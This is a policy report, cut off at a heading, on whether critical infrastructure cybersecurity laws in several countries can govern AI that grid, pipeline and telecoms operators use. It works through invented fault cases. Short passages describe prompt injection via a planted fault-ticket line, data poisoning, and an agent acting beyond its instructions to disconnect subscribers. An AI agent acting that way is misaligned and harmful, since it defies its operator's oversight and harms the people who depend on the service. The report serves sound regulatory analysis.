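# Can Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Law Govern the AI That Operators Use?

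## How designated-operator laws work and where operators use AI

Critical infrastructure cybersecurity laws place security duties on companies that run essential services, such as electricity grids, pipelines, telephone and internet networks, railways and banks. The American grid standards date from 2008. The other main examples, in Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States and Australia, date from 2018 or later, and some still lack the detailed rules they need to operate.

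Legislators wrote these laws mainly with hackers in mind. When the Government of Canada (2026) announced that its new statute had received Royal Assent, the public safety minister presented it as protection "from malicious cyber actors". But the companies under these laws also run AI systems, which can fail without being hacked. A model that predicts electricity demand can become less accurate as conditions change, a supplier can ship a faulty update, and software with permission to change network settings can change the wrong one.

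A government worried about such failures can write a new law for AI or try using its existing powers over grid, pipeline and telecoms companies. Using existing powers is appealing because a regulator, a reporting channel and a scale of fines may already be in place. Whether those powers fit AI depends on how the laws work.

### The common parts of the laws

In this report, "designated operator", Canada's term, means any company that a critical infrastructure law places under these duties, either by name or because of its size and sector. The Government of Canada's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2026) has one list of vital services and systems and another of classes of operators, with a regulator for each class. Any company that belongs to a class is a designated operator. The federal cabinet can amend both lists by order, so it can add an industry without going back to Parliament.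 Australia starts from the physical asset and places the duties on its "responsible entity", which Miralis, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe as generally whoever owns the asset, holds its licence or is otherwise responsible for operating it.

Once designated, a company must write and follow a security programme, a plan of risk controls. Under the Canadian text, an operator has 90 days from joining a class to establish a programme with steps to manage its cybersecurity risks, protect its critical systems from compromise, detect incidents and limit their impact. The risks expressly include those from the supply chain and from third-party products and services. The operator must also give the regulator the programme, or access to it, within those 90 days, although the regulator can extend the period. The operator must begin a review on each anniversary unless regulations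 set other dates, complete it within 60 days, and tell the regulator within 30 more days whether anything changed. It must also notify the regulator of any material change in its supply chain or its use of third-party products, which could matter a good deal when the new product is an AI model.

These duties apply to particular systems rather than everything the company owns. Canada's Act covers a "critical cyber system", meaning one whose compromise could affect the continuity or security of a vital service. Many of these systems are operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as substations, pumps and valves. Office systems can count as well. For the British reforms, the UK government's *Summary of the Bill* gives the example of a water company, whose relevant systems might range from pump controls and water-quality monitors to the customer billing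 platform.

Designated-operator laws also commonly require operators to report incidents to a regulator or a national cyber agency, usually with a short first notice followed by a fuller account. Countries differ over what counts as an incident, particularly whether it must involve an attacker.

Governments can also intervene before the next review of a security programme by issuing directions, which are binding orders to an operator to do something or stop doing it. The British Bill would let ministers issue directions to regulators as well as companies in response to imminent threats to national security. Canada's new statute gives the federal government separate powers to compel action against threats to the telecommunications system.

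Regulators use audits and inspections to check whether what happens on site matches the programme. The operator's own auditors do some of this work, and officials with powers to demand documents or enter premises do some. Breaching any of the other duties can lead to penalties, mostly fines.

Most of these duties concern process. A British operator must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, and the statute largely leaves the operator and its regulator to decide what those are. A security programme can therefore cover an AI model even though the legislature never had AI models in mind. But an operator can also write an orderly programme that barely mentions its AI models, and a regulator may need some technical knowledge to notice.

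### The regimes in December 2026

**Canada.** Parliament passed the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act on its second attempt. The first, Bill C-26, passed both chambers but died when Prime Minister Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, before the Commons had dealt with the Senate's amendments (The Wire Report, *Cybersecurity regulations not yet ready to go under Bill C-8*, 2026). Bill C-8 revived most of it and received Royal Assent on 15 June 2026. The bill's changes to the Telecommunications Act took effect at once, but the new Act's provisions start only on days that the cabinet fixes by order. The Government of Canada's official text, current to 17 June 2026, marks every provision "not in force", and Schedule 2, the list of operator classes, is an empty table. Canada will have no designated operators under the Act until the cabinet brings it into force and fills that table.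 Six existing bodies will supervise operators, including the Canadian Energy Regulator for energy and the Minister of Industry, whose department already oversees telecoms.

**United Kingdom.** The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 are in force and cover energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. Twelve regulators oversee them, including the energy ministry and Ofgem, the energy regulator, for electricity and gas in Great Britain. The UK government describes the regime as "all-hazards", meaning that operators must manage risks from equipment failure, human error and power cuts as well as from hackers. Ordinary telecoms networks fall under a separate law, the Telecommunications Security Act 2021, which the communications regulator Ofcom oversees.

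The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend the NIS Regulations and extend them to data centres, managed service providers (firms that run other companies' IT) and large load controllers, which manage electricity use by smart appliances and car chargers. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, a power that is relevant where the supplier sells AI. Ministers introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, and it passed the Commons on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) page. It is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after Royal Assent, the parts on incident reporting, directions and critical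 suppliers will need secondary legislation before they take effect.

On 19 October 2026, late in the Bill's passage, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how "AI cyber security incidents" happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The stated aim is protection against AI-enabled cyber risks. That sounds closer to attackers who use AI than to a grid company whose own model has gone wrong, though much will depend on the secondary legislation.

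**European Union.** The NIS2 Directive replaced the first NIS Directive of 2016, on which the British regulations are based. It covers energy, transport, telecoms, water, health and many other sectors. Most of the companies it covers are included because of their sector and size. Member states must pass their own laws to implement a directive, so a grid company in Germany is subject to a German statute and German authorities. The deadline for passing these laws was 17 October 2024, and in November 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing it. NIS2 has been in force since January 2023, but an operator's duties, and the date they began, depend on the country.

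The **United States** has no single statute of this kind. For the high-voltage grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP), which become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates pipeline cybersecurity. It began issuing security directives to pipeline companies in 2021, after a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major East Coast fuel line. These directives lapse after about a year unless TSA renews them, and in November 2024 the agency proposed a permanent rule to replace them. Telecoms companies report network outages to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

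The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would impose one reporting duty across sixteen sectors, but it does not require a security programme. Companies do not have to comply until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes the rule. Poireault (2026) reports in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that CISA published a draft in April 2024, then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and a target of May 2026. When he wrote on 28 September, CISA had given no update on a new September target. Frank Balonis, a security executive at Kiteworks, told him that about 316,000 organisations are in scope.

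Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 is in force and covers assets in eleven sectors, including energy and communications. The Department of Home Affairs administers it. Depending on the asset, the responsible entity must enter it on a government register, report certain cyber incidents and run a risk management programme. In November 2025, the government moved telecoms security duties into the Act from separate legislation. An upper tier of assets, called "systems of national significance", carries extra duties. The government keeps those designations confidential to avoid advertising targets, but Miralis and colleagues cite reports of more than 200.

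The three industries that matter most below therefore meet different laws in different places.

| | Electricity grids | Pipelines | Telecoms networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act | Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act | Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act and Telecommunications Act |
| United Kingdom | NIS Regulations 2018 | NIS Regulations 2018 | Telecommunications Security Act 2021 |
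| European Union | National laws under NIS2 | National laws under NIS2 | National laws under NIS2 |
| United States | NERC CIP; CIRCIA once its rule is final | TSA directives; CIRCIA once its rule is final | FCC outage reporting; CIRCIA once its rule is final |
| Australia | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act |

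### What operators use AI for

In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published the fullest official account of AI in these settings, a guidance document on AI in operational technology. They published it with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A table in the guidance sorts uses of AI by how close the software is to the machinery. The table includes both established and potential uses and gives no adoption figures, so it is better evidence of where AI can be used than of how many companies use it.

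Engineers have used statistical models and machine learning in critical infrastructure for many years. A machine-learning model finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict or classify. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later, as did AI agents, which can take actions by themselves, such as changing a network setting.

A regulator cares more about what happens to a system's output than about which technique the system uses. In many of the uses the agencies list, the output goes to a person. Some models analyze data from a plant's supervisory system for early signs of a failing component and alert the staff. Others predict when equipment will need maintenance, or recommend an action to the control room. The agencies work through a fictional example in which a company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. They record a modest risk, that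 the company may replace equipment too early if the model is wrong.

Closer to the machinery, AI controls equipment automatically, with no person in between. Some modern controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves and trip breakers, run lightweight pre-trained models. The agencies mention using them for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a process in a known safe state. The models may act faster than anyone could check, but they are easier to test than a chatbot because they are small and have narrow tasks.

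The agencies place agents and language models at the other end of their table, on the business networks, where they improve workflows or help analyse data that the company has exported from the plant. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions in operational technology. This is advice, and the nine agencies did not make it binding by publishing it.

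The most familiar prediction in a grid company is the demand forecast. A model uses the weather, the calendar and recent consumption to estimate how many megawatts customers will draw, and staff schedule power stations to match. In a pipeline company, leak detection software compares flow and pressure along the line and raises an alarm when the readings are inconsistent. Machine learning can improve both, and a person normally decides what to do next. A telecoms network, by contrast, consists largely of computers, and operators already change its settings through software, so an agent that can issue commands can do what an engineer does without new equipment. Guidance for pumps and turbines fits this industry less well, and the agencies' description of agents as confined to the business side probably fits it least of all.

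The line between advice and control is also less clear in practice. The CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance warns that staff who rely on an AI system can miss safety-critical information that the system misses, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Forecasts that nobody has questioned for two years in effect control what the operator does, even if they are called advice. The loss of skill also weakens the fallback, which is the manual or conventional means of keeping a service running with the AI system switched off. A regulator who orders a company to switch off a model relies on that fallback.

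Two other risks from the agencies' list come up repeatedly. One is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data, even if nobody changes the model. The other is the difficulty of explaining a model's answers, which slows repairs and makes audits harder.

The operator is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to use. The developer, which builds or updates the model, is often a supplier that the operator does not control. The agencies advise operators to agree on roles and responsibilities with the manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any firm that integrates or manages the system. An operator with a strong bargaining position can write these into a contract, but a small pipeline company buying a standard product may have to accept the terms it is offered.

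### Three invented test cases

Laws of this kind are hard to compare in the abstract, so this report tests them against three faults. The faults, including their numbers, are invented, and none involves an attacker.

In **the forecast case**, a grid operator uses a machine-learning model to predict demand. Consumption patterns have shifted since the developer trained it, and the model has drifted. One day its forecast is 1,200 megawatts too low, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Staff rely on the forecast and schedule too little generation. Reserves cover most of the gap, but 60,000 customers lose power for two hours. The model's output was only advisory, and it is hard to say when the fault began because the drift built up gradually, with no single event that caused it.

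**The leak case.** A pipeline company uses an AI leak detector from an outside supplier. Overnight, the supplier installs an update that makes the detector less sensitive. The pipeline then leaks for six hours without triggering an alarm. The supplier, as developer, made the mistake, but the legal duties fall first on the pipeline company as deployer. The pipeline may also keep delivering to customers while the leak harms soil, water and neighbours, and a law that covers only interrupted service might not cover that harm.

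In the agent case, a telecoms operator has given an AI agent valid credentials (a login and its permissions) so that it can adjust the network. The agent changes the routes that traffic takes and cuts off 2 million subscribers for four hours. That is 8 million subscriber-hours, compared with 120,000 customer-hours in the forecast case. No one broke in, and the network accepted the command because the agent's account was authorized to give it. In the system's logs, the change might look much like an engineer's mistake.

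Each case could instead have been a near miss, a fault that somebody caught or that happened to cause no significant harm. A shift engineer might distrust the forecast and schedule an extra power station. A patrol might happen to walk past the leak ten minutes after it starts. The agent's change might go in at three in the morning, and a colleague might reverse it before anyone tries to make a call. The model, the update and the agent would be just as faulty, but the regulator would be much less likely to hear about them.

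## Which operators, systems and AI suppliers the law reaches

A regulator can act on any of the three test cases only if some company owes it a duty. Laws that name the companies they cover leave out different companies than laws that set thresholds.

### Named companies and thresholds

The TSA's pipeline directives apply to owners and operators the agency has notified that their system is critical. A pipeline company that hasn't been notified has no duties under the directives, even if it uses AI extensively. This approach leaves little doubt about who is covered and lets officials include a small company that supplies an airport, but they have to identify that company first.

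The EU decides which companies to cover mainly by size. NIS2 generally applies to companies in its listed sectors that are at least medium-sized, which means roughly 50 staff or €10 million in turnover. It covers some companies, including providers of public telecoms networks, whatever their size. Because officials don't have to decide case by case, the law can cover thousands of companies at once, but each company has to work out for itself whether it is covered. A gas business with 40 staff will usually be exempt, even if a whole district depends on it.

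Other countries measure the service rather than the company. Australia's Act treats an electricity network as critical if it ultimately serves at least 100,000 customers, and the minister can declare other assets critical individually. In the United States, NERC's standards apply to companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, broadly the equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, and exclude local distribution. Under Britain's NIS Regulations, a company that meets the threshold for its industry automatically becomes an operator, and a regulator can designate one that falls short. For electricity distribution, the threshold is the potential to disrupt supply to more than 250,000 consumers. The 60,000 customers in the forecast case would not determine whether the company meets that threshold, because the test is how many it could cut off.

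The British Bill would add more thresholds. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), the Bill as introduced would cover data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing load, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. It would also cover load controllers that manage at least 300 megawatts of car chargers, heaters, batteries and similar devices. The load-controller threshold may matter for AI because a company that uses software to decide when several hundred thousand cars charge would itself be an operator, even if it owned no wires or power stations.

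Canada's cabinet will list the classes of operators that the Act covers, and it could define a class broadly or so narrowly that only a few companies fit. Mondaq's *Government re-introduces cybersecurity bill for vital federal industries* gives the six vital services and systems from the 2025 draft: telecoms, interprovincial or international pipelines and power lines, nuclear energy, federally regulated transport, banking, and clearing and settlement. The provinces control most Canadian electricity generation and distribution, and the cabinet can add only businesses within Parliament's authority. The Act therefore doesn't cover a gas line that begins and ends in Alberta or a utility that only distributes power within one province, although several provinces apply NERC's standards to their high-voltage grids. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-8* (Charland, 2025) lists the lack of a small-business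 exemption among the complaints that the government had left unanswered, though the cabinet could still define the classes to exclude small firms.

None of these methods depends on how much AI a company uses or what it lets the AI do. The law can cover a large utility that uses AI only to draft emails but not a small one that gives an AI agent control of its switches. Where a regulator can designate companies individually, heavy reliance on AI might be a reason to designate one, provided that the statutory test of disruption is also met.

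### Whether the AI is inside the regulated system

A designated operator owes its duties for particular systems, so the next problem is whether a given model belongs to one of them.

The Government of Canada's Act defines a "cyber system" broadly, as interdependent digital services, technologies, assets or facilities that together receive, transmit, process or store information. The definition easily covers an AI model and the servers it runs on. Whether they are also a "critical cyber system" depends on how a compromise of their confidentiality, integrity or availability could affect a vital service. A demand forecast, for example, meets this test if false figures could lead to a shortage, even if no one has ever tampered with them. A model can therefore be part of a regulated system even if a fault in it turns out not to be a reportable incident.

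The critical system must also be one that the operator "owns, controls or operates". A model on the operator's own servers meets this condition. A forecasting service on a supplier's cloud is a harder case, because the supplier owns and runs the model while the operator controls the data it sends and what its staff do with the forecast. A regulator could argue that the forecast and the scheduling software form one system under the operator's control. If that argument fails, the model still counts as a third-party service, and the operator's security programme must include managing the risks of using it. The operator would, however, have no direct duty to protect the model itself.

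In EU and British law, a "network and information system" includes electronic communications networks, any device or group of connected devices that processes digital data automatically under a program, and the data that those networks and devices handle for their own operation and maintenance. Almost any AI model runs on a system that meets this definition. The required link to the service narrows the duty. NIS2 covers the systems that a company uses for its operations or to provide its services, and the British regulations cover those on which the essential service relies. Neither link depends on ownership, so coverage of a cloud model is clearer than it is in Canada. A British operator could still argue that its service does not rely on a forecast that staff are free to ignore, but the argument would be weak if staff never ignore it.

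NERC's term, "BES Cyber System", is much narrower. BES stands for bulk electric system, the high-voltage grid. A programmable device qualifies if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes of when it was needed or went wrong, harm equipment that the grid needs to operate reliably. The company must ignore backup equipment when it judges this effect. It then groups the qualifying devices into systems by function and ranks each system as high, medium or low impact.

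The table applies these definitions to three ways of setting up a model in an electricity company. Its classifications are interpretations, and a regulator or court could view a particular installation differently.

| | Canada | EU and UK | NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the operator's premises that advises staff | Inside if a wrong output could affect the service | Inside if the operator uses it for its operations (EU) or the service relies on it (UK) | Inside only if its failure would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes |
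| Cloud model that only advises | Uncertain, but the operator must manage it as a third-party risk | Same test as on the premises | Usually outside |
| Agent that can change settings on the live network | Inside | Inside | Inside if a wrong command could do harm within 15 minutes |

Under the 15-minute rule, a forecasting model that staff use in the morning to schedule power stations for an evening peak is probably not part of a BES Cyber System, because a bad forecast does its harm hours later. A model that predicts demand five minutes ahead and feeds the result straight to generators could well be part of one. The rule focuses the company on equipment that could bring down the grid at once, which was sensible when the worry was an intruder in the control room, but it is poorly suited to errors that do their harm slowly.

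An advisory model can still fall under NERC's standards because of where it runs. If its server is inside the same electronic perimeter as a medium- or high-impact system, many of the protections also apply to that server, because an intruder could use it to reach the other systems inside. They would not apply if the same model ran on an office server or in a supplier's cloud. An operator could therefore reduce its duties by moving its forecasting from the control centre to the cloud, even though the forecast would be just as important.

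The agent is the easiest of the three to classify because the account it logs in with and the network equipment it commands belong to the operator, even if the model behind it runs on somebody else's computers. The operator in this case is a telecoms company. NIS2 would reach the system, as would Canada's Act once it is in force. In Britain, the Telecommunications Security Act would apply instead, because the Bill expressly excludes public telecoms networks and services from the list of essential-service operators.

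In all these regimes, the operator first decides which systems are in scope. A company that describes a model as decision support may leave it out in good faith, but it also has a financial reason to do so. A regulator would learn more from how often staff depart from the model's advice than from the model's label in the security programme.

### Reaching the supplier through the operator

In the leak case, the law places the duty on a company other than the one at fault. The law usually handles this by having the operator pass duties to its suppliers by contract. NIS2 requires operators to address the security of their direct suppliers, including product quality and development practices. Australian risk management programmes must address supply-chain hazards. Canada's Act has separate provisions on mitigating supply-chain and third-party risks, supported by guidelines. Under all three regimes,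 the regulator deals with the operator, who in turn deals with the supplier.

NERC has the most detailed version, a supply-chain standard called CIP-013. It covers high- and medium-impact systems and some of the equipment that protects them. A grid company must have a plan for assessing the risks of what it buys. Its purchasing process must cover a list of subjects, including whether the vendor will report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the company will check that software is genuine and unaltered, and how the company and vendor will control the vendor's remote access.

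CIP-013 does not apply to pipelines, but suppose a grid company bought a fault detector and received an equally bad update. The update would pass the software check because it came from the vendor unaltered. The vendor would have no vulnerability to disclose if it believed the new version was an improvement. The standard is good at catching forged updates but was not written to catch genuine ones that make the product worse. NERC also does not check the actual contract terms, or whether the vendor keeps to them, under the standard. This is partly because the federal law behind the standards covers users, owners and operators of the grid, but not the companies that sell to them.

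Canada's telecoms powers put more pressure on suppliers, though they still work through the operator. Under the text of Bill C-8 that Parliament published before Royal Assent, the cabinet can forbid telecoms companies from using anything from a named supplier, and the minister can forbid them from upgrading a specified product. Charland traces the cabinet's power to the government's 2022 plan to keep the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE out of Canadian networks. A banned supplier can lose its Canadian telecoms customers without compensation from the government, but the ban does not require the supplier to fix or explain its model.

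### Regulating the supplier directly

The British Bill would go further by applying directly to suppliers in two ways. The first covers managed service providers. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a firm qualifies if it provides its service on a continuing basis through a connection to the customer's systems, and has at least 50 staff and more than €10 million in turnover or assets. This route would cover a firm that remotely manages the IT used to monitor operational technology, but not one that only provides operational technology, such as an industrial control system or sensors for a gas network.

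The supplier in the leak case falls between the two examples. It has remote access and maintains its product, which resembles a managed service. But if it sells leak detectors and sends out updates, a regulator could easily class it with the sensor makers. A start-up with 30 employees would be too small to be covered either way. The existing rules for cloud computing, which have the same size limit, may already cover a supplier that offers its model as a cloud service.

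The second route is designation as a critical supplier. The supplier must sell goods or services directly to a regulated company and rely on network and information systems to do so. The regulator must also conclude that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt essential services, and that the disruption would likely have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in at least part of the country. The disruption can spread through the connection between supplier and customer even if deliveries continue as normal.

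Before designating, the regulator has to consider whether the customer could get the product elsewhere, whether the customer's own duties already deal with the risk, and whether another regulator has the supplier in hand. It must give the supplier written reasons and a chance to respond. The power extends to suppliers outside the UK. (A separate clause on AI agents has caused its own dispute about foreign AI firms, which belongs with the powers of inspection.)

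A six-hour leak at one pipeline would probably not justify designating the company that makes its leak detector. The case for designation would be much stronger if most British pipelines used the same detector and had no ready alternative. Even then, rules about the security of the supplier's own systems might not require the supplier to test whether a new model still finds leaks.

The word "directly" raises another difficulty because many AI products involve several companies. For example, a specialist firm may sell the operator a network assistant built on a large AI laboratory's language model. The specialist is the direct supplier, so the regulator could not designate the laboratory unless it also sells to regulated companies itself. Yet a change to the laboratory's model could affect every product built on it.

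### Who should answer for the model

The requirement to consider the customer's own duties gives some priority to the operator's responsibility, and there is a good argument for this. The operator makes many of the decisions that determine how much harm a bad model can do. The pipeline company decides whether the AI detector is its only alarm or works alongside a conventional one. The telecoms operator chose to give its agent credentials that could cut off 2 million people. A developer that sells the same model to hospitals and games studios may not know that a network depends on it. Holding one company responsible also lets the regulator get problems fixed without first settling a dispute between two companies.

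One objection to regulating only the operator is that it cannot answer for something it can neither see nor test. The pipeline company might have tested the detector for six months before buying it, only for the supplier to change it afterwards. The company did not have the training data or any record of what the supplier had changed. It would still have a duty to the regulator, even though it learned of the change only through the leak. The supplier would have no such duty, although it was best placed to prevent the fault.

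This reply is only partly convincing in the leak case. The operator did not have to allow overnight updates. It could have insisted on approving each one, kept the old version running in parallel, and tested the new one on recordings of past leaks to see whether it raised the alarm. It did not need access to the model's internals to do any of this. The reply is stronger for a hosted model, because the supplier may withdraw the old version when it chooses, and a small customer has little chance of changing that.

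An operator's bargaining power also depends on timing. It can more easily ask for control over updates before it signs a contract than after its staff have forgotten how to do the job without the model. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argue for safeguards now, before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that correcting problems becomes difficult and prohibitively expensive.

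The law can divide responsibility between companies, as the British Bill already does for load control. If a load controller authorises a third party that can adjust the signals sent to chargers and heaters, both companies come under the regulations. The same approach would suit AI suppliers that can change a live model. The operator would be responsible for permissions, connections and acceptance tests, and the supplier for testing its updates and giving notice of them. That seems fairer than making either company responsible for everything, but a regulator would have to be able to identify the supplier and enforce the rules against it, possibly abroad. The EU AI Act also places some duties on suppliers, though in a different way.

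### Designating the AI sector itself

Some American groups want the government to start with the AI companies. *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The sector would cover organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. It would include model developers, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

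The report uses four tests from CISA's proposed framework. A sector must provide common functions, its disruption must be debilitating, existing arrangements must be inadequate, and designation must bring useful coordination. Americans for Responsible Innovation contends that AI qualifies because other sectors depend on a handful of foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on, so a weakness in one can affect many users. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives some support to the claim that existing arrangements are inadequate. It points out that data centres have no designation of their own and that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them.

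Designation brings enforceable duties in Canada or Britain, but in the United States, designating a sector mainly brings government attention and help. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), former homeland security official Matt Hayden says the benefits include incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often free. Binding requirements would need more than designation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation separately asks Congress to let the executive set security baselines.

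Hayden expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, but he thinks an existing sector such as IT could cover them. He noted that the space and cloud industries had made similar requests. He predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead. Jessica Maksimov, the report's co-author, prefers CISA, which already manages eight sectors. Johnson writes that the Commerce and Treasury departments have had prominent roles in AI policy under the Trump administration.

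The civil liberties objection is more serious. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI industry groups have spent months pushing for more freedom to exchange information about American citizens with federal law enforcement. He presents critical infrastructure status as a way to get both that freedom and more public funding, at a time when the public increasingly mistrusts AI laboratories and data centres. Congress could set security baselines without allowing companies and law enforcement to exchange more information about citizens. But companies that lobby for designation may care more about government help and information than about the baselines.

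The proposal would do less for the three test cases than its breadth suggests, because it mainly aims to protect AI companies from attack and none of the three faults involves an attacker. The "primary purpose" test would also include a large AI laboratory in the sector but could leave out a firm that makes leak detectors with some machine learning inside, since that firm's primary purpose is probably pipelines.

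## Which AI faults count as incidents or risks under the law

After establishing that a model is part of a regulated system, a regulator still needs a legal basis for examining the model's mistakes. Designated-operator laws provide two, because they require operators to manage certain risks in advance and to treat certain events as incidents once they happen. Whether an AI fault falls under either duty depends on how the legislature worded it, and the wording matters most when there has been no attack.

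### How AI fails in operation

The nine agencies' guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), lists ten kinds of risk that AI brings into operational technology, though the agencies say the list is incomplete. Only one is labeled cybersecurity, and it covers attackers who manipulate a model, its data or the software around it. Most of the rest, such as poor data, drift and false alarms, can arise without an attacker.

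A demand forecast shows how drift works. The developer fits the model to past records so that it captures, say, how many megawatts a cold weekday evening adds. Then households install solar panels and heat pumps, or a data centre opens, and the same weather goes with a different level of demand, but the model keeps applying the old relationship. In spring 2020, pandemic lockdowns changed electricity use within days, and forecasts built on earlier springs overestimated demand. Slow drift is harder to notice than such a sudden error, because each week's error is only slightly larger than the last and the grid's reserves absorb it. The agencies note that changes to a production process can also degrade a model, so a company might cause drift itself by upgrading a compressor.

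Bad input data can make a model produce the same wrong number even if the model hasn't drifted. If a temperature feed sticks at 18°C during a cold snap, the model will forecast demand for a mild evening. The agencies say that good sensor data is hard to collect across scattered sites, and that rare safety-related cases are hard to capture. A leak detector may therefore have been trained on very few real leaks.

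Often neither problem is visible in the output. A forecasting model normally returns a figure even if today's inputs are nothing like its training data. Unless the developer has added a measure of uncertainty, "30,000 megawatts" looks the same on the control room screen whether the true figure will be 30,100 or 31,200. Language models also hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false answers. An engineer who asks an assistant for a valve's pressure limit could get a neatly formatted number that isn't in any manual.

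Alarms can fail by going off too often as well as by staying silent. The agencies therefore tell operators to compare a model's false positives with the base rate of real events. Suppose a detector checks a pipeline once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and wrongly reports a leak in one check out of a thousand. If the line has two real leaks a year and the detector catches both, they will be mixed in with about 526 false alarms. Only one alarm in 264 will be genuine, and staff will soon stop responding urgently. The supplier might then raise the alarm threshold, which reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss smaller leaks. The update in the leak case could easily be a well-meant fix of this kind.

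The pipeline company would not notice such an update, because the supplier changes the model but not the display or the connection to the control system. A hosted model can also be replaced unnoticed, since the operator's software sends requests to the same address and receives replies in the same format. Conventional software can change unnoticed too, but its testers can often specify what the program should do with a given input. A new version of a learned model may be more accurate on average but worse on one rare type of leak, and its developer may not find out until such a leak occurs.

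Attackers can cause some of these errors. With adversarial input, they alter the data a model receives so that it gives a particular answer. For example, a thief who taps a pipeline might try to keep the flow and pressure readings within the pattern the detector treats as normal. With data poisoning, attackers contaminate the training data instead.

Planted instructions, which security specialists call prompt injection, work on language models because a model receives both its orders and its working material as text. For example, if a network agent reads customers' fault tickets and one ticket includes a line telling it to withdraw certain routes, the agent may obey, and the attacker needs no password because the agent already has one.

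An agent can also exceed its task without anyone misleading it. An engineer might ask it to relieve congestion on one link, and it might move the traffic onto equipment that can't carry the load. The company never asked for that, but the agent's credentials allowed it. A valid command from a human engineer can also do great damage. In July 2022, staff at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers removed a routing filter during an upgrade, and more than 12 million customers lost service, many of them for about a day. Britain's AI minister told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". He announced a specialist government capability to respond to major ones.

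AI advice becomes more dangerous as it gets more reliable, because people are less likely to check it. If an engineer checks a forecast by hand every morning and finds no errors for 700 days, a sensible manager will probably give that engineer other work. If the model is then wrong on day 701, no one is checking. An investigator could fairly call this a model error or a staffing error.

The last type of failure involves more than one company. If ten grid operators use ten unrelated models, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious error on a given day, the chance that all ten fail that day is one in 10²⁰. If they all use the same model, and the day's weather exposes a weakness in it, the chance could be close to 1%. All ten would also be short of power at once, so none could help its neighbours. In July 2024, CrowdStrike, a legitimate supplier, released a faulty update to its security software.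 No attacker was involved, but the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

### Definitions that require an attacker

American and Australian definitions leave out most of these failures. The US federal definition of an incident, on which CIRCIA relies, covers an occurrence that jeopardises an information system, or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it, "without lawful authority". CIRCIA's own definition excludes occurrences that threaten harm but don't cause it, so near misses don't count even if an attacker is responsible. It also excludes incidents caused in good faith at the system owner's specific request.

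"Without lawful authority" is about permission rather than motive. In the agent case, the more natural view is that the telecoms operator's agent had authority to issue the command and issued a bad one. A regulator could instead argue that the company authorised the agent to adjust routes but not to disconnect 2 million people. But no company authorises the harm from an engineer's typing error either, so on this reading almost every misconfiguration would be a cyber incident and the three words would exclude very little.

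The TSA's pipeline directives use the same phrase but usefully extend it to events that a company is still investigating as possible cybersecurity incidents, before it knows whether the cause was malicious or benign. If a pipeline company's leak detector goes silent for no known reason, the failure could therefore count as a cybersecurity incident until the supplier traces it to a software problem.

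NERC's definition for the high-voltage grid describes an incident as "a malicious act or suspicious event" that compromises, or attempts to compromise, the electronic or physical defences around the more important systems, or that disrupts, or attempts to disrupt, the operation of a BES Cyber System. "Suspicious event" could cover things that no one can yet explain, but a bad forecast hardly seems suspicious once engineers have traced it to drift.

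Australia's Act lists unauthorised access to computer data or programs, unauthorised modification of them, and unauthorised impairment of a computer's communications, availability, reliability, security or operation. These harms are broad, and "reliability" in particular would suit AI faults. But access, modification or impairment is unauthorised only if the person who causes it isn't entitled to do so. Model drift would therefore not be covered, because it happens without anyone doing anything to the model.

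### Definitions based on effects

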